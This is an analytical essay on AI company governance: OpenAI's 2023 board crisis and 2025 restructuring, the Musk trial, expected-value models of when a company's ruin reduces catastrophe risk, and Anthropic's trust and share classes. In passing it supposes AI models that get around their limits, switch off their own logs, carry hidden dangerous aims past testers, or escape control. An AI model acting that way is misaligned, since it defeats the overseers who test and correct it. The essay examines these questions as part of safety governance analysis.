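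Microsoft's offer also meant that the directors could refuse to give in, lose OpenAI, and still fail to keep AGI away from the profit motive. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's work might have stopped for a while, but if they had moved to Microsoft together, it would have continued at an ordinary company, under the same chief executive and outside the nonprofit's authority.

This third explanation seems the most important, because it accounts for how much damage the directors' mistakes did. Companies often bungle the dismissal of a chief executive without losing nearly all their staff in a weekend. An ordinary board also has the support of the shareholders who elected it, while OpenAI's largest investor was on Altman's side. Better preparation might still have saved the directors. If Murati had publicly supported them and they had published part of the memo on the first day, the staff might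 have split, though we can't tell from a single case whether that would have been enough.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares in the corporation and spend the money from them on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

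OpenAI mainly argued that neither donations nor capped returns could pay for what it needed to do. Altman said that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit" before 2019. By 2024 the capped structure had also become an obstacle, because competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. In OpenAI's latest funding rounds, some investors had insisted on the right to withdraw from commitments, or get their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure.

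The argument has some support in OpenAI's founding documents. The Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A nonprofit that controlled a company nobody would fund might have no influence over AGI. OpenAI also promised that the change would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

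Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Its signatories included 10 former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who doubt that regulation can make companies bear the full cost of the harm they cause. They argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and benefited from doing so, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

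The legal argument starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to serve anyone's private gain. Building AGI is only a means to that end. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it is beyond their powers, even if directors with no financial interest approve the action.

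The letter argues that giving up control would be such a threat, because decisions about AGI would pass to directors with no legally enforceable duty to the public. A fair price would not solve the problem, since no amount of money could buy back the same influence. The letter compares the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

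The signatories also challenged the argument that OpenAI needs the money to stay ahead of its rivals. They argued that its lead would benefit humanity only if OpenAI would handle winning better than its rivals would. They doubted that it would, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of computing power to the team working on the safety of AGI. They thought the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. If the worry was China, they argued, OpenAI could offer its staff and computing power to another American developer.

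The letter is less convincing about money, because it does not explain where billions of dollars would come from if the caps stayed. It does point out that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying investors' returns required ending nonprofit control. Events supported this objection, since OpenAI dropped the proposal to end that control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, and has kept raising money with a nonprofit in control.

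The events of 2023 suggest that the control the signatories wanted to protect was weaker in practice than on paper. But the failure of a safeguard was a poor reason for OpenAI to remove it instead of repairing it. The letter proposed repairs, including appointing directors with relevant expertise, giving them their own staff and budget, and having management answer them promptly.

### The structure since October 2025

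OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation reportedly received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest.

The foundation's percentage is the share of the company's value that belongs to it. Its power over the company comes from separate rights to appoint and remove all the PBC's directors. Microsoft can therefore own slightly more of the company than the foundation does without having more say over who runs it.

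If the company raised money by issuing one new share for every four existing shares, and the foundation bought none of them, the foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 21%, but it would still appoint every director. Under the December 2024 plan, by contrast, the foundation would have had a very valuable stake but no control.

The power to appoint directors matters less if the same people sit on both boards, because they are in effect supervising themselves. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, was also a director of the PBC. The attorneys general therefore gave the foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the PBC's board.

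The attorneys general also required the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and gave Kolter's committee the power to halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

Whether the directors may consider shareholders' returns depends on what counts as a safety issue. If testers want two more months to investigate a model that gets around its limits, the directors must not weigh the lost revenue. But moving engineers from work on testing tools to a new shopping feature looks like an ordinary business decision, in which returns do count, although it may leave the next model less well tested.

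Investors also gained because their returns were no longer capped, although the foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, now had rights until 2032 that included models built after AGI, and an independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The board could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that AGI had arrived.

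Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he did not claim to be able to value OpenAI's technology. The open letter's objection was about control, so the size of the stake does not answer it.

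A repeat of November 2023 could still go badly for the foundation, since the staff could again threaten to leave and their shares are now worth far more. But OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft because it buys computing power from more suppliers. The safety committee also has a more limited power to order delays, which may be easier to use because a two-month delay does not force employees to choose between their board and a popular chief executive.

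### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued it, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. He also sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome because he owned a competing AI company. Altman replied that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity".

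The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, produced much of the testimony about Altman's dismissal. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours and that the judge accepted its finding, which was advisory. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury decided that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

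OpenAI won the case, but the jury did not rule on whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and warned of a precedent "to loot charities", Free Press Journal reported. The trial also did not settle whether the directors of a charity like OpenAI may give up control of AGI, the question raised in the open letter. No court had to decide that question because the attorneys general had negotiated a settlement that kept the nonprofit in control.

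Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. It had not decided when to sell them and said "it may be a while", because some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and quoted an analyst who saw few other sources for the capital it needs. OpenAI had still not listed by early December.

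If OpenAI listed its shares, new shareholders could not elect its board as long as the foundation kept its special rights. But the listing would change the position of employees, who in 2023 stood to lose a single share sale. They could sell their shares on any trading day and would see within minutes how a delayed model affected the price.

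## Is a ruined company a smaller disaster than a harmed society?

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman did not set out to ruin OpenAI. One of them, Helen Toner, told the Wall Street Journal, "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI" (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She also denied that they had wanted to slow its work. But her remark to OpenAI's lawyer implied that she did not think a board with a duty to humanity always has to save the company it oversees.

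OpenAI's Charter supports Skeet's view. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. Some readers of the Charter thought OpenAI should have prepared its staff for this from the start, as a fire service warns trainees that they may have to enter burning buildings. Skeet argued that the board existed to take profit out of its decisions. If the mission required caution, she wrote, caution was a worthy goal even if it was hard to sell to investors.

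Casey Newton was more divided in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written for Platformer during the crisis. He argued that it will never matter to most people how much OpenAI was worth, only what it built and how it used it. But the directors were also stewards of OpenAI as an institution, and he thought they had failed entirely in that role.

Others considered the board reckless. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that its directors could have set back the world's progress toward the "tremendous benefits" of AI. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, calls the promise to stop competing strange. It rejects the idea that any six people could decide how fast and how safely AI should develop, and argues that the crisis also damaged the wider effort to make AI safe.

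Khosla feared OpenAI's collapse would delay benefits to the public, and the INSEAD writers feared it would make AI less safe. None of these critics claimed that losing the company would be worse than a catastrophe for society. The disagreement is about what would happen after a company's ruin.

### When ruin is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of a disaster for society if the company carries on, and q the chance if it collapses. L is society's loss in a disaster, V is the loss from the collapse itself, and B is the value of any benefits to society that the collapse prevents or delays.

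If the company carries on, society's expected loss is p × L. If the company collapses, the expected loss is q × L + V + B. Ruin is therefore the better choice if

(p − q) × L > V + B.

The harm a disaster would do to society is relevant to whether a company should accept ruin only to the extent that its ruin would change the chance of that disaster. If the chance is the same either way, ruining the company achieves nothing, however terrible the disaster would be. People who argue that a company's ruin is the smaller disaster usually compare only the size of the two losses.

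Suppose the company is worth $1.75 trillion and the disaster would kill all 330 million Americans. US agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide, for example, whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, which makes L about $4,700 trillion. If B is zero, the company's ruin is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.037 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700.

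| If the company's ruin makes the chance of disaster... | Change in expected harm | Net result after losing $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| fall by 1 percentage point | $47 trillion less | $45 trillion gain |
| fall by 0.01 points | $0.5 trillion less | $1.3 trillion loss |
| stay the same | none | $1.75 trillion loss |
| rise by 1 percentage point | $47 trillion more | $49 trillion loss |

The official value comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, so nobody designed it for the death of a whole country. It gives a total far greater than the value of everything Americans own. But this L leaves out people in other countries and future generations.

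The result also depends on how bad the disaster is, and a company's ruin is clearly the smaller harm only when the disaster would be enormous. If the disaster would kill one million Americans, L is $14.2 trillion, and ruining the company is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 12 percentage points. If the disaster would cause $500 billion of damage and no deaths, L is smaller than V, and ruining the company isn't worthwhile even if it prevents a disaster that was otherwise certain. Amodei warned of damage of roughly that size from AI agents taking over the internet.

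### What a collapse destroys

Market value is a poor measure of V because, if the company disappeared, its rivals would earn some of the profits its investors expected. The data centres and the staff's skills would also survive. Suppose 200 million customers have to switch to a rival's model worth $100 a year less to each of them, and the rival takes two years to catch up. The customers would lose $40 billion in total, about 2% of the company's $1.75 trillion market value.

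V could also be higher than the market value. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a hospital that had built its records system around the model would face sudden disruption. Suppliers and lenders might fail too. But part of the market value may already reflect benefits from future models, and adding all of B would then count those benefits twice.

Errors in V hardly matter for the largest disasters. Even if the true loss were ten times the market value, the necessary reduction in risk would be only 0.37 percentage points. Errors matter much more for the disaster that would kill a million people, where changing V from $1.75 trillion to $40 billion lowers the necessary reduction in risk from 12 percentage points to 0.3.

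### Who takes over the work

The replacement effect is the extent to which rivals take over the staff, computing power and work of a company that stops. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff could have had this effect. Rivals could also buy a bankrupt company's chips cheaply.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if the company carries on. If it collapses and the staff scatter to universities and small firms, the chance falls to 4%. If they move together to a less careful rival, it rises to 6%. In the example with 330 million lives at stake, the directors should accept ruin only if they are at least 52% sure that the staff will scatter. That threshold would be 50% if losing the company cost nothing, so the $1.75 trillion loss adds only two percentage points. The rest of the threshold depends on how the risk changes with where the staff go. If the rival is so careless that the chance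 of disaster rises to 8%, the directors have to be about 76% sure.

Anthropic makes this argument about itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company has dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if its models became too dangerous, partly because of this concern.

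Other companies reason similarly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its protections if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its own protections stayed stronger than the rival's.

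Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this comparison reliably. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, and they often can't see what protections a rival uses. A director who predicts that a rival will be less careful relies on the same poor information.

The replacement effect also depends on the type of harm. Harm from bad AI medical advice grows with the number of users, and it increases if a careful company's users move to a careless one. But if the danger is that a misaligned model escapes or spies steal a model, each developer is a separate source of risk, and having one fewer may help even if its customers go elsewhere.

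How a company closes may matter more than the closure itself. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges one of the leading companies to close voluntarily and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. If a company gave up hundreds of billions of dollars for this reason, governments might take the danger seriously, and rivals might see that slowing down together was possible. The post concedes that the closure alone would probably not produce good regulation. To preserve its safety research, the post suggests, the company could stop building new models and spend all its remaining money on safety and coordination.

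One reader replied that only OpenAI or Anthropic could get the attention of the public and policymakers this way, because most people would take the same announcement from any other company as an unprofitable business's excuse. In a discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down* on another forum, a commenter expected the US government to give the work to a different military contractor. p − q may be close to zero if the commenter is right, but it could be large if the post is right. The events of 2023 don't show which is right, because OpenAI's directors never told the public that the company's models were too dangerous to build.

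A failed company's resources could also go to a public body. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the nationalized companies make AI as useful as possible to society instead of pursuing AGI. Public ownership would preserve much of the company's value and keep its staff and computers away from a careless rival. But a government might want AGI for military reasons, and the work would then continue with less outside scrutiny.

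### When nobody knows the probabilities

A board cannot measure p − q, because it would have to predict what its rivals, its staff and the government would do after a collapse that has never happened. The condition may therefore seem useless.

They don't need an exact figure, however. For the largest disasters, they mainly need to know whether ruin would raise or lower the risk, and they can investigate some of what determines this, such as who has offered jobs to the staff, which rivals have spare computing power, and who would own the models after a bankruptcy. A decision to carry on also depends on a guess about p − q, even if nobody writes it down.

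If the directors still can't tell whether ruining the company would help society, they should not do it. But they may have good reason to delay a release. A two-month delay that costs $5 billion is worth it if it reduces the chance of a $4.7 quadrillion disaster by at least about one in a million. A delay is also reversible, and the extra tests may give the directors the information they lack.

Another problem with these tiny thresholds is that almost any suspicion could justify ruining a company. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and each life has the official American value, L is $114 quadrillion. Ruining a $1.75 trillion company is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 1 in 65,000. But a chief executive who believed that the company's survival reduced the risk by the same amount could use this calculation to justify hiding a bad test result from the board.

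One solution is for directors to ignore differences in risk that they can't support with evidence. For example, they might require good reason to believe that ruin would lower the risk by at least one percentage point. In the American example, a reduction of that size would avoid $47 trillion of expected harm, 27 times the value of the company, so the case for ruin does not have to depend on tiny probabilities. The drawback is that the directors would ignore some smaller but real risks.

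Surveys of experts do not solve the problem, because their estimates are for the whole world. The risk could be 10% even if the collapse of any one company would barely change it.

### If the board can act only once

A board that risks the company may fail and lose its power. Newton concluded that OpenAI's board had "overplayed its hand", and he expected that no one else in the industry would try something similar for a long time. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, described the nonprofit board that emerged from the crisis as entirely subordinate to Altman and the financial interests behind him.

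Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and would also disband the team working on keeping AI under human control. These changes came a year after the dismissal and may have had other causes.

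If the attempt fails, the company stays in business with a weaker board, and the chance of disaster may then be higher than p. Suppose success would lower the chance by one percentage point and failure would raise it by half a point. The attempt then reduces the risk on average only if it has more than a 1 in 3 chance of succeeding.

If the directors can challenge the company only once, they may do better to wait. Suppose acting now would lower the risk by one point, and there is a 30% chance of a later crisis in which acting would lower it by five. Waiting would lower the risk by 1.5 points on average, provided the board keeps its power until then.

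A board that saves its power for a worse crisis might not still have it when that crisis comes. Investors and staff may have more money at stake by then, which would make the board easier to defeat. Directors who always wait for something worse also never restrain anyone. They can avoid part of this problem by using smaller powers regularly. If a board has delayed several releases and explained why each time, employees will be less surprised when it delays a very profitable one.

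### The cost of waiting

If AGI would save lives, ruining a company that is building it could lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest form of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die from a dangerous operation but will die from the disease without it.

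At the official US value per life, one day's deaths are a loss of $2.4 trillion. If a company's collapse delayed the end of all these deaths by one day, B would be larger than the company's $1.75 trillion value. The table shows, for a world of 8 billion people, how much the collapse would have to reduce the chance of human extinction to save more lives than would be lost to the delay.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Necessary reduction in the chance of extinction |
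|---|---|---|
| One day | 170,000 | 0.002 percentage points |
| Two months | 10 million | 0.13 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| Five years | 310 million | 3.9 points |

These figures put the harm from delay as high as possible, because they are based on the assumption that AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, though new medicines usually need long trials first. But the figures also show that a long delay is justified only if it substantially reduces risk.

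Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

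That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If a successful launch would give people very long lives, another year's wait is worthwhile roughly when it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year.

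Suppose a year's research would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of 1.1%. In Bostrom's models, the risk of death is a constant 2.5% a year, so this delay would not be worthwhile. But 170,000 deaths a day in a population of 8 billion is only about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the delay is worthwhile. The models therefore seem to overstate the harm of a short delay by a factor of about three.

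Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be justified for their sake. People alive today also disagree about how long to wait, because those who are old or seriously ill have less to lose from an early launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity, and a director would still have this motive after selling their shares.

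Bostrom's paper argues more strongly against ruining a company than against letting a board delay a release. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn most about its dangers during that pause, because they could study the real system. He adds that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. An insulated board could meet that condition, but it has to survive until AGI exists.

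He also warns that badly planned pauses could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, everyone may dismiss the next warning.

The harm from delay and the replacement effect partly offset each other. If rivals quickly take over a ruined company's work, the public waits little longer for new medicines, so B is small. If nobody takes over, B is large, but the collapse also delays the danger and gives safety researchers more time. Khosla's complaint about lost benefits is therefore strongest when Anthropic's warning about rivals is weakest. Both apply at full strength only if rivals are careless enough to increase the danger and much slower to deliver the benefits.

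### One company among several

The other version of the comparison argument is that bad governance at one company matters little compared with the danger of misaligned AI. Scott Alexander made a form of this argument in 2015, and Yudkowsky and Soares still make a similar one. In its policy, Anthropic makes the related point that the overall risk depends on several developers. But it uses this point to explain why it won't promise to take certain precautions alone, and does not claim that its own governance is unimportant.

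Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. The table shows how one company can change that risk.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five companies at 2% each | 9.6% |
| One of the five becomes completely safe | 7.8% |
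| One closes, and the other four rise to 2.5% each | 9.6% |
| One company's example leads all five to halve their risk | 4.9% |
| A leader at 6% and four others at 1% each | 9.7% |
| That leader becomes completely safe | 3.9% |

When the five companies are alike, making one of them perfectly safe removes only about a fifth of the danger, which supports the case for limits on the whole industry. But in the American example, that reduction of 1.8 percentage points still avoids about $86 trillion of expected harm, nearly 50 times the value of the company. Closing one company can therefore be worthwhile even if it is a modest part of the problem, unless its rivals become more dangerous as a result.

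A company matters far more if it leads the field or if others copy it, and less if the risks are not independent. If all five companies use the same flawed training method, and the same hidden fault would cause a catastrophe at any of them, the total risk could be 2%, and closing one company would not reduce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is much greater than 2%. If each of the five companies had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.999%, and removing one company would lower it only to 99.99%. That would avoid about $0.4 trillion of harm, less than the company is worth. This explains how they can fear AI more than most people do and still expect little from a change at any one company.

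Misgovernment can also lead to misaligned AI reaching the public, for example if staff are afraid to report a worrying test or managers do not pass the report on to the board. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, made this argument in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to OpenAI's safety committee and two other oversight bodies after the company dismissed them in October 2026. They wrote that the freedom to work with outside experts without fear, under clear procedures, "is itself an essential safety mechanism". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which they dispute.

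Suppose 10% of a company's new models have a dangerous hidden aim, and its testers detect 80% of these. If the board hears every warning and stops those models, 2% of the company's new models are dangerous and still reach the public. If half of the warnings never reach the board, the figure is 6%. If one of the five companies goes from 2% to 6%, the total risk in the example rises from 9.6% to 13.3%.

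If the tests detect nothing, better governance can't help. All of the dangerous models, 10% of the total, would reach the public no matter how honest the staff or how independent the board. Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI is close to this situation, and if they are right, it makes little difference who runs any one company. But if testers can detect even some of the dangerous models, it matters whether the people in charge listen to them.

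## Why mission-led companies drift toward profit, and Anthropic's trust

Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days, but a company can also give up its safeguards slowly. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to shed social commitments under market pressure. It can happen even if nearly all the shareholders would rather keep them. Anthropic has tried to prevent it with a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company, and since November 2026 it has had to do so as a listed company.

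### How shareholders sell safeguards they want to keep

Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders care about more than money, but that they act on their other values only when they feel responsible for what happens. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, their argument depends on a takeover bid that would make a company more profitable and more harmful.

Suppose an AI company spends a lot on safety testing. A bidder who plans to drop the testing can afford to offer $10 per share more than the market price. One shareholder has 100 shares, so she gains $1,000 if she sells. She also believes that untested models would do serious harm, and she would pay $1 million to prevent it. But the company has so many shareholders that her decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome. Preventing the harm therefore counts for just $1 in her decision, so she sells.

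If a million shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins. The shareholders together gain $1 billion and allow a harm that they would have paid $1 trillion to prevent. Each would have refused to sell only if they had a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so a company with a few large owners can resist such a bid more easily.

Directors who want to keep control can anticipate the takeover bid. Their simplest defence is to drop the testing themselves, which raises the share price and leaves the bidder little to gain. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to make as much money as possible for shareholders, so Hart and Zingales expect companies to drift toward profit even when no bidder appears.

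The result depends on shareholders selling rather than voting. In a takeover, she gets the $1,000 only if she sells, and her sale hardly ever affects whether the harm occurs. If shareholders instead voted on whether to drop the testing, and all shares would rise by $10 if the proposal passed, her vote would be as unlikely to affect the gain as the harm. She would be weighing an expected gain of a tenth of a cent against an expected harm of $1, and would vote to keep the testing.

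A founder who wants to prevent drift can write the commitment into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or give control of the board to something like a charitable foundation that shareholders cannot remove. All three take power away from shareholders. Foundation-owned companies are more common in Europe than in the United States. *Amoral Drift* reviews research suggesting that these companies are fairly profitable and can protect a mission, especially if the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers.

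### Staff and suppliers who own shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both took power away from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat comes from superstakeholders. These are employees and suppliers who own shares and also provide something the company cannot do without. If an ordinary shareholder dislikes a delay and sells, someone else buys the shares and the company carries on, but it may have to stop work if its engineers leave or its supplier withholds computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

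Shares also change how much risk these people want the company to take. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of tripling a company's value and a 40% chance of ruining it. An engineer who earns only a salary gains nothing if the company triples in value and may lose her job if it fails, so she opposes the plan. If she also has $2 million in shares, the plan raises their expected value to $3.6 million, and she may support it. She has little reason to fear for her job, because other AI companies would hire her. Similarly, a supplier that is owed money wants its customer to survive, and owning shares gives it a reason to want the customer to grow as well.

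Startups pay people in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An AI company that refused to do this would struggle to hire researchers or get enough chips, so it can't easily avoid creating superstakeholders.

The reasoning in the takeover example also applies when staff leave, even if nobody buys shares in the company. If a less careful rival offers an engineer an extra $5 million, she receives all of it, while her departure alone barely weakens the careful company. If hundreds of engineers get such offers, the careful company has to match them or lose the staff, and it may cut safety spending to pay for matching them.

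The main evidence for the theory is the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, but *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its explanation of the revolt is speculative. Employees may also want safeguards themselves, particularly at a company that recruited them by promising to be careful. Their shares give them a financial reason to favor profit, but the theory cannot establish that money outweighs everything else they care about.

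### Changing how the company pays

One possible remedy is to tie pay to safety. Companies already use performance share units, which typically give an employee more or fewer shares after three years depending on results. An AI company could give its staff more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

However, safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it gains a lot of influence over employees' pay. The board usually has this job, but a board drifting toward profit could set easy goals. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. Timing is another difficulty. A biased model or a copyright violation may come to light within three years, but some dangers could take decades to appear, and few people would accept a job if they had to wait that long for their pay. Staff also have a reason not to look for accidents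 if they lose shares whenever someone discovers one.

The other proposed remedy is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay staff and suppliers in cash. With a corporate social responsibility bond, the company repays the lenders only if it fails to meet its social goals. If it raised $10 billion this way, breaking its safety commitments would cost it $10 billion, so shareholders would want that only if they expected to gain more. Flexible low-yield paper is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If the lenders' new shares made up a fifth of the company, someone who had owned 10% would be left with 8%.

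Few investors would buy this debt, since bondholders get their money back only if the company breaks its promises. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has commitments of about $70.7 billion falling due in a single year, roughly 540 times what OpenAI raised from donors as a nonprofit. A listed company, unlike a private startup, could offer such debt to ordinary savers, but it would have to find a great many generous ones. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had broken its promises.

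### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic explains on its website that this legal form lets directors balance the public's interests against shareholders' financial interests, but does not make directors directly accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's. The trust gets its power from a special class of shares, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The original plan was for the trust to elect three of five directors once Anthropic had raised enough money. The board now has seven seats.

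Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before going public, describes five classes of shares. The table also draws on Zinner's reading of the final prospectus and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
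| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Most shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own together | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

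The founders' 50.1% does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Each owns about 240 million, together roughly a tenth of the company. They could give nearly all of these away and still control the general vote. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders.

This blocks the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes. But the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. The trust's share has no expiry date, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

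Founder control does not by itself protect a mission, because founders who hold extra votes can use them to pursue profit as well as to resist pressure for it. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

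### The trustees

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Their Class T share pays them none of the company's profits, and they cannot sell it. OpenAI's overseeing nonprofit is less insulated from the profit motive, because it owns shares in the company and grows richer as the company does.

The trustees appoint one another by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance but do not need its approval. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the concern that people on such short terms would not come to feel like owners of the company. Some studies of foundation-owned firms suggest that this feeling is important. Renewal may solve the problem, although a trustee who wants another year has to stay on good terms with the others.

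The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. These trustees may be hard to intimidate, but they will probably need expert help to judge whether a model that switches off its own log is dangerous.

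Anthropic's trustees also cannot stop a release themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, who supervise the managers. At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit's safety committee can order a halt.

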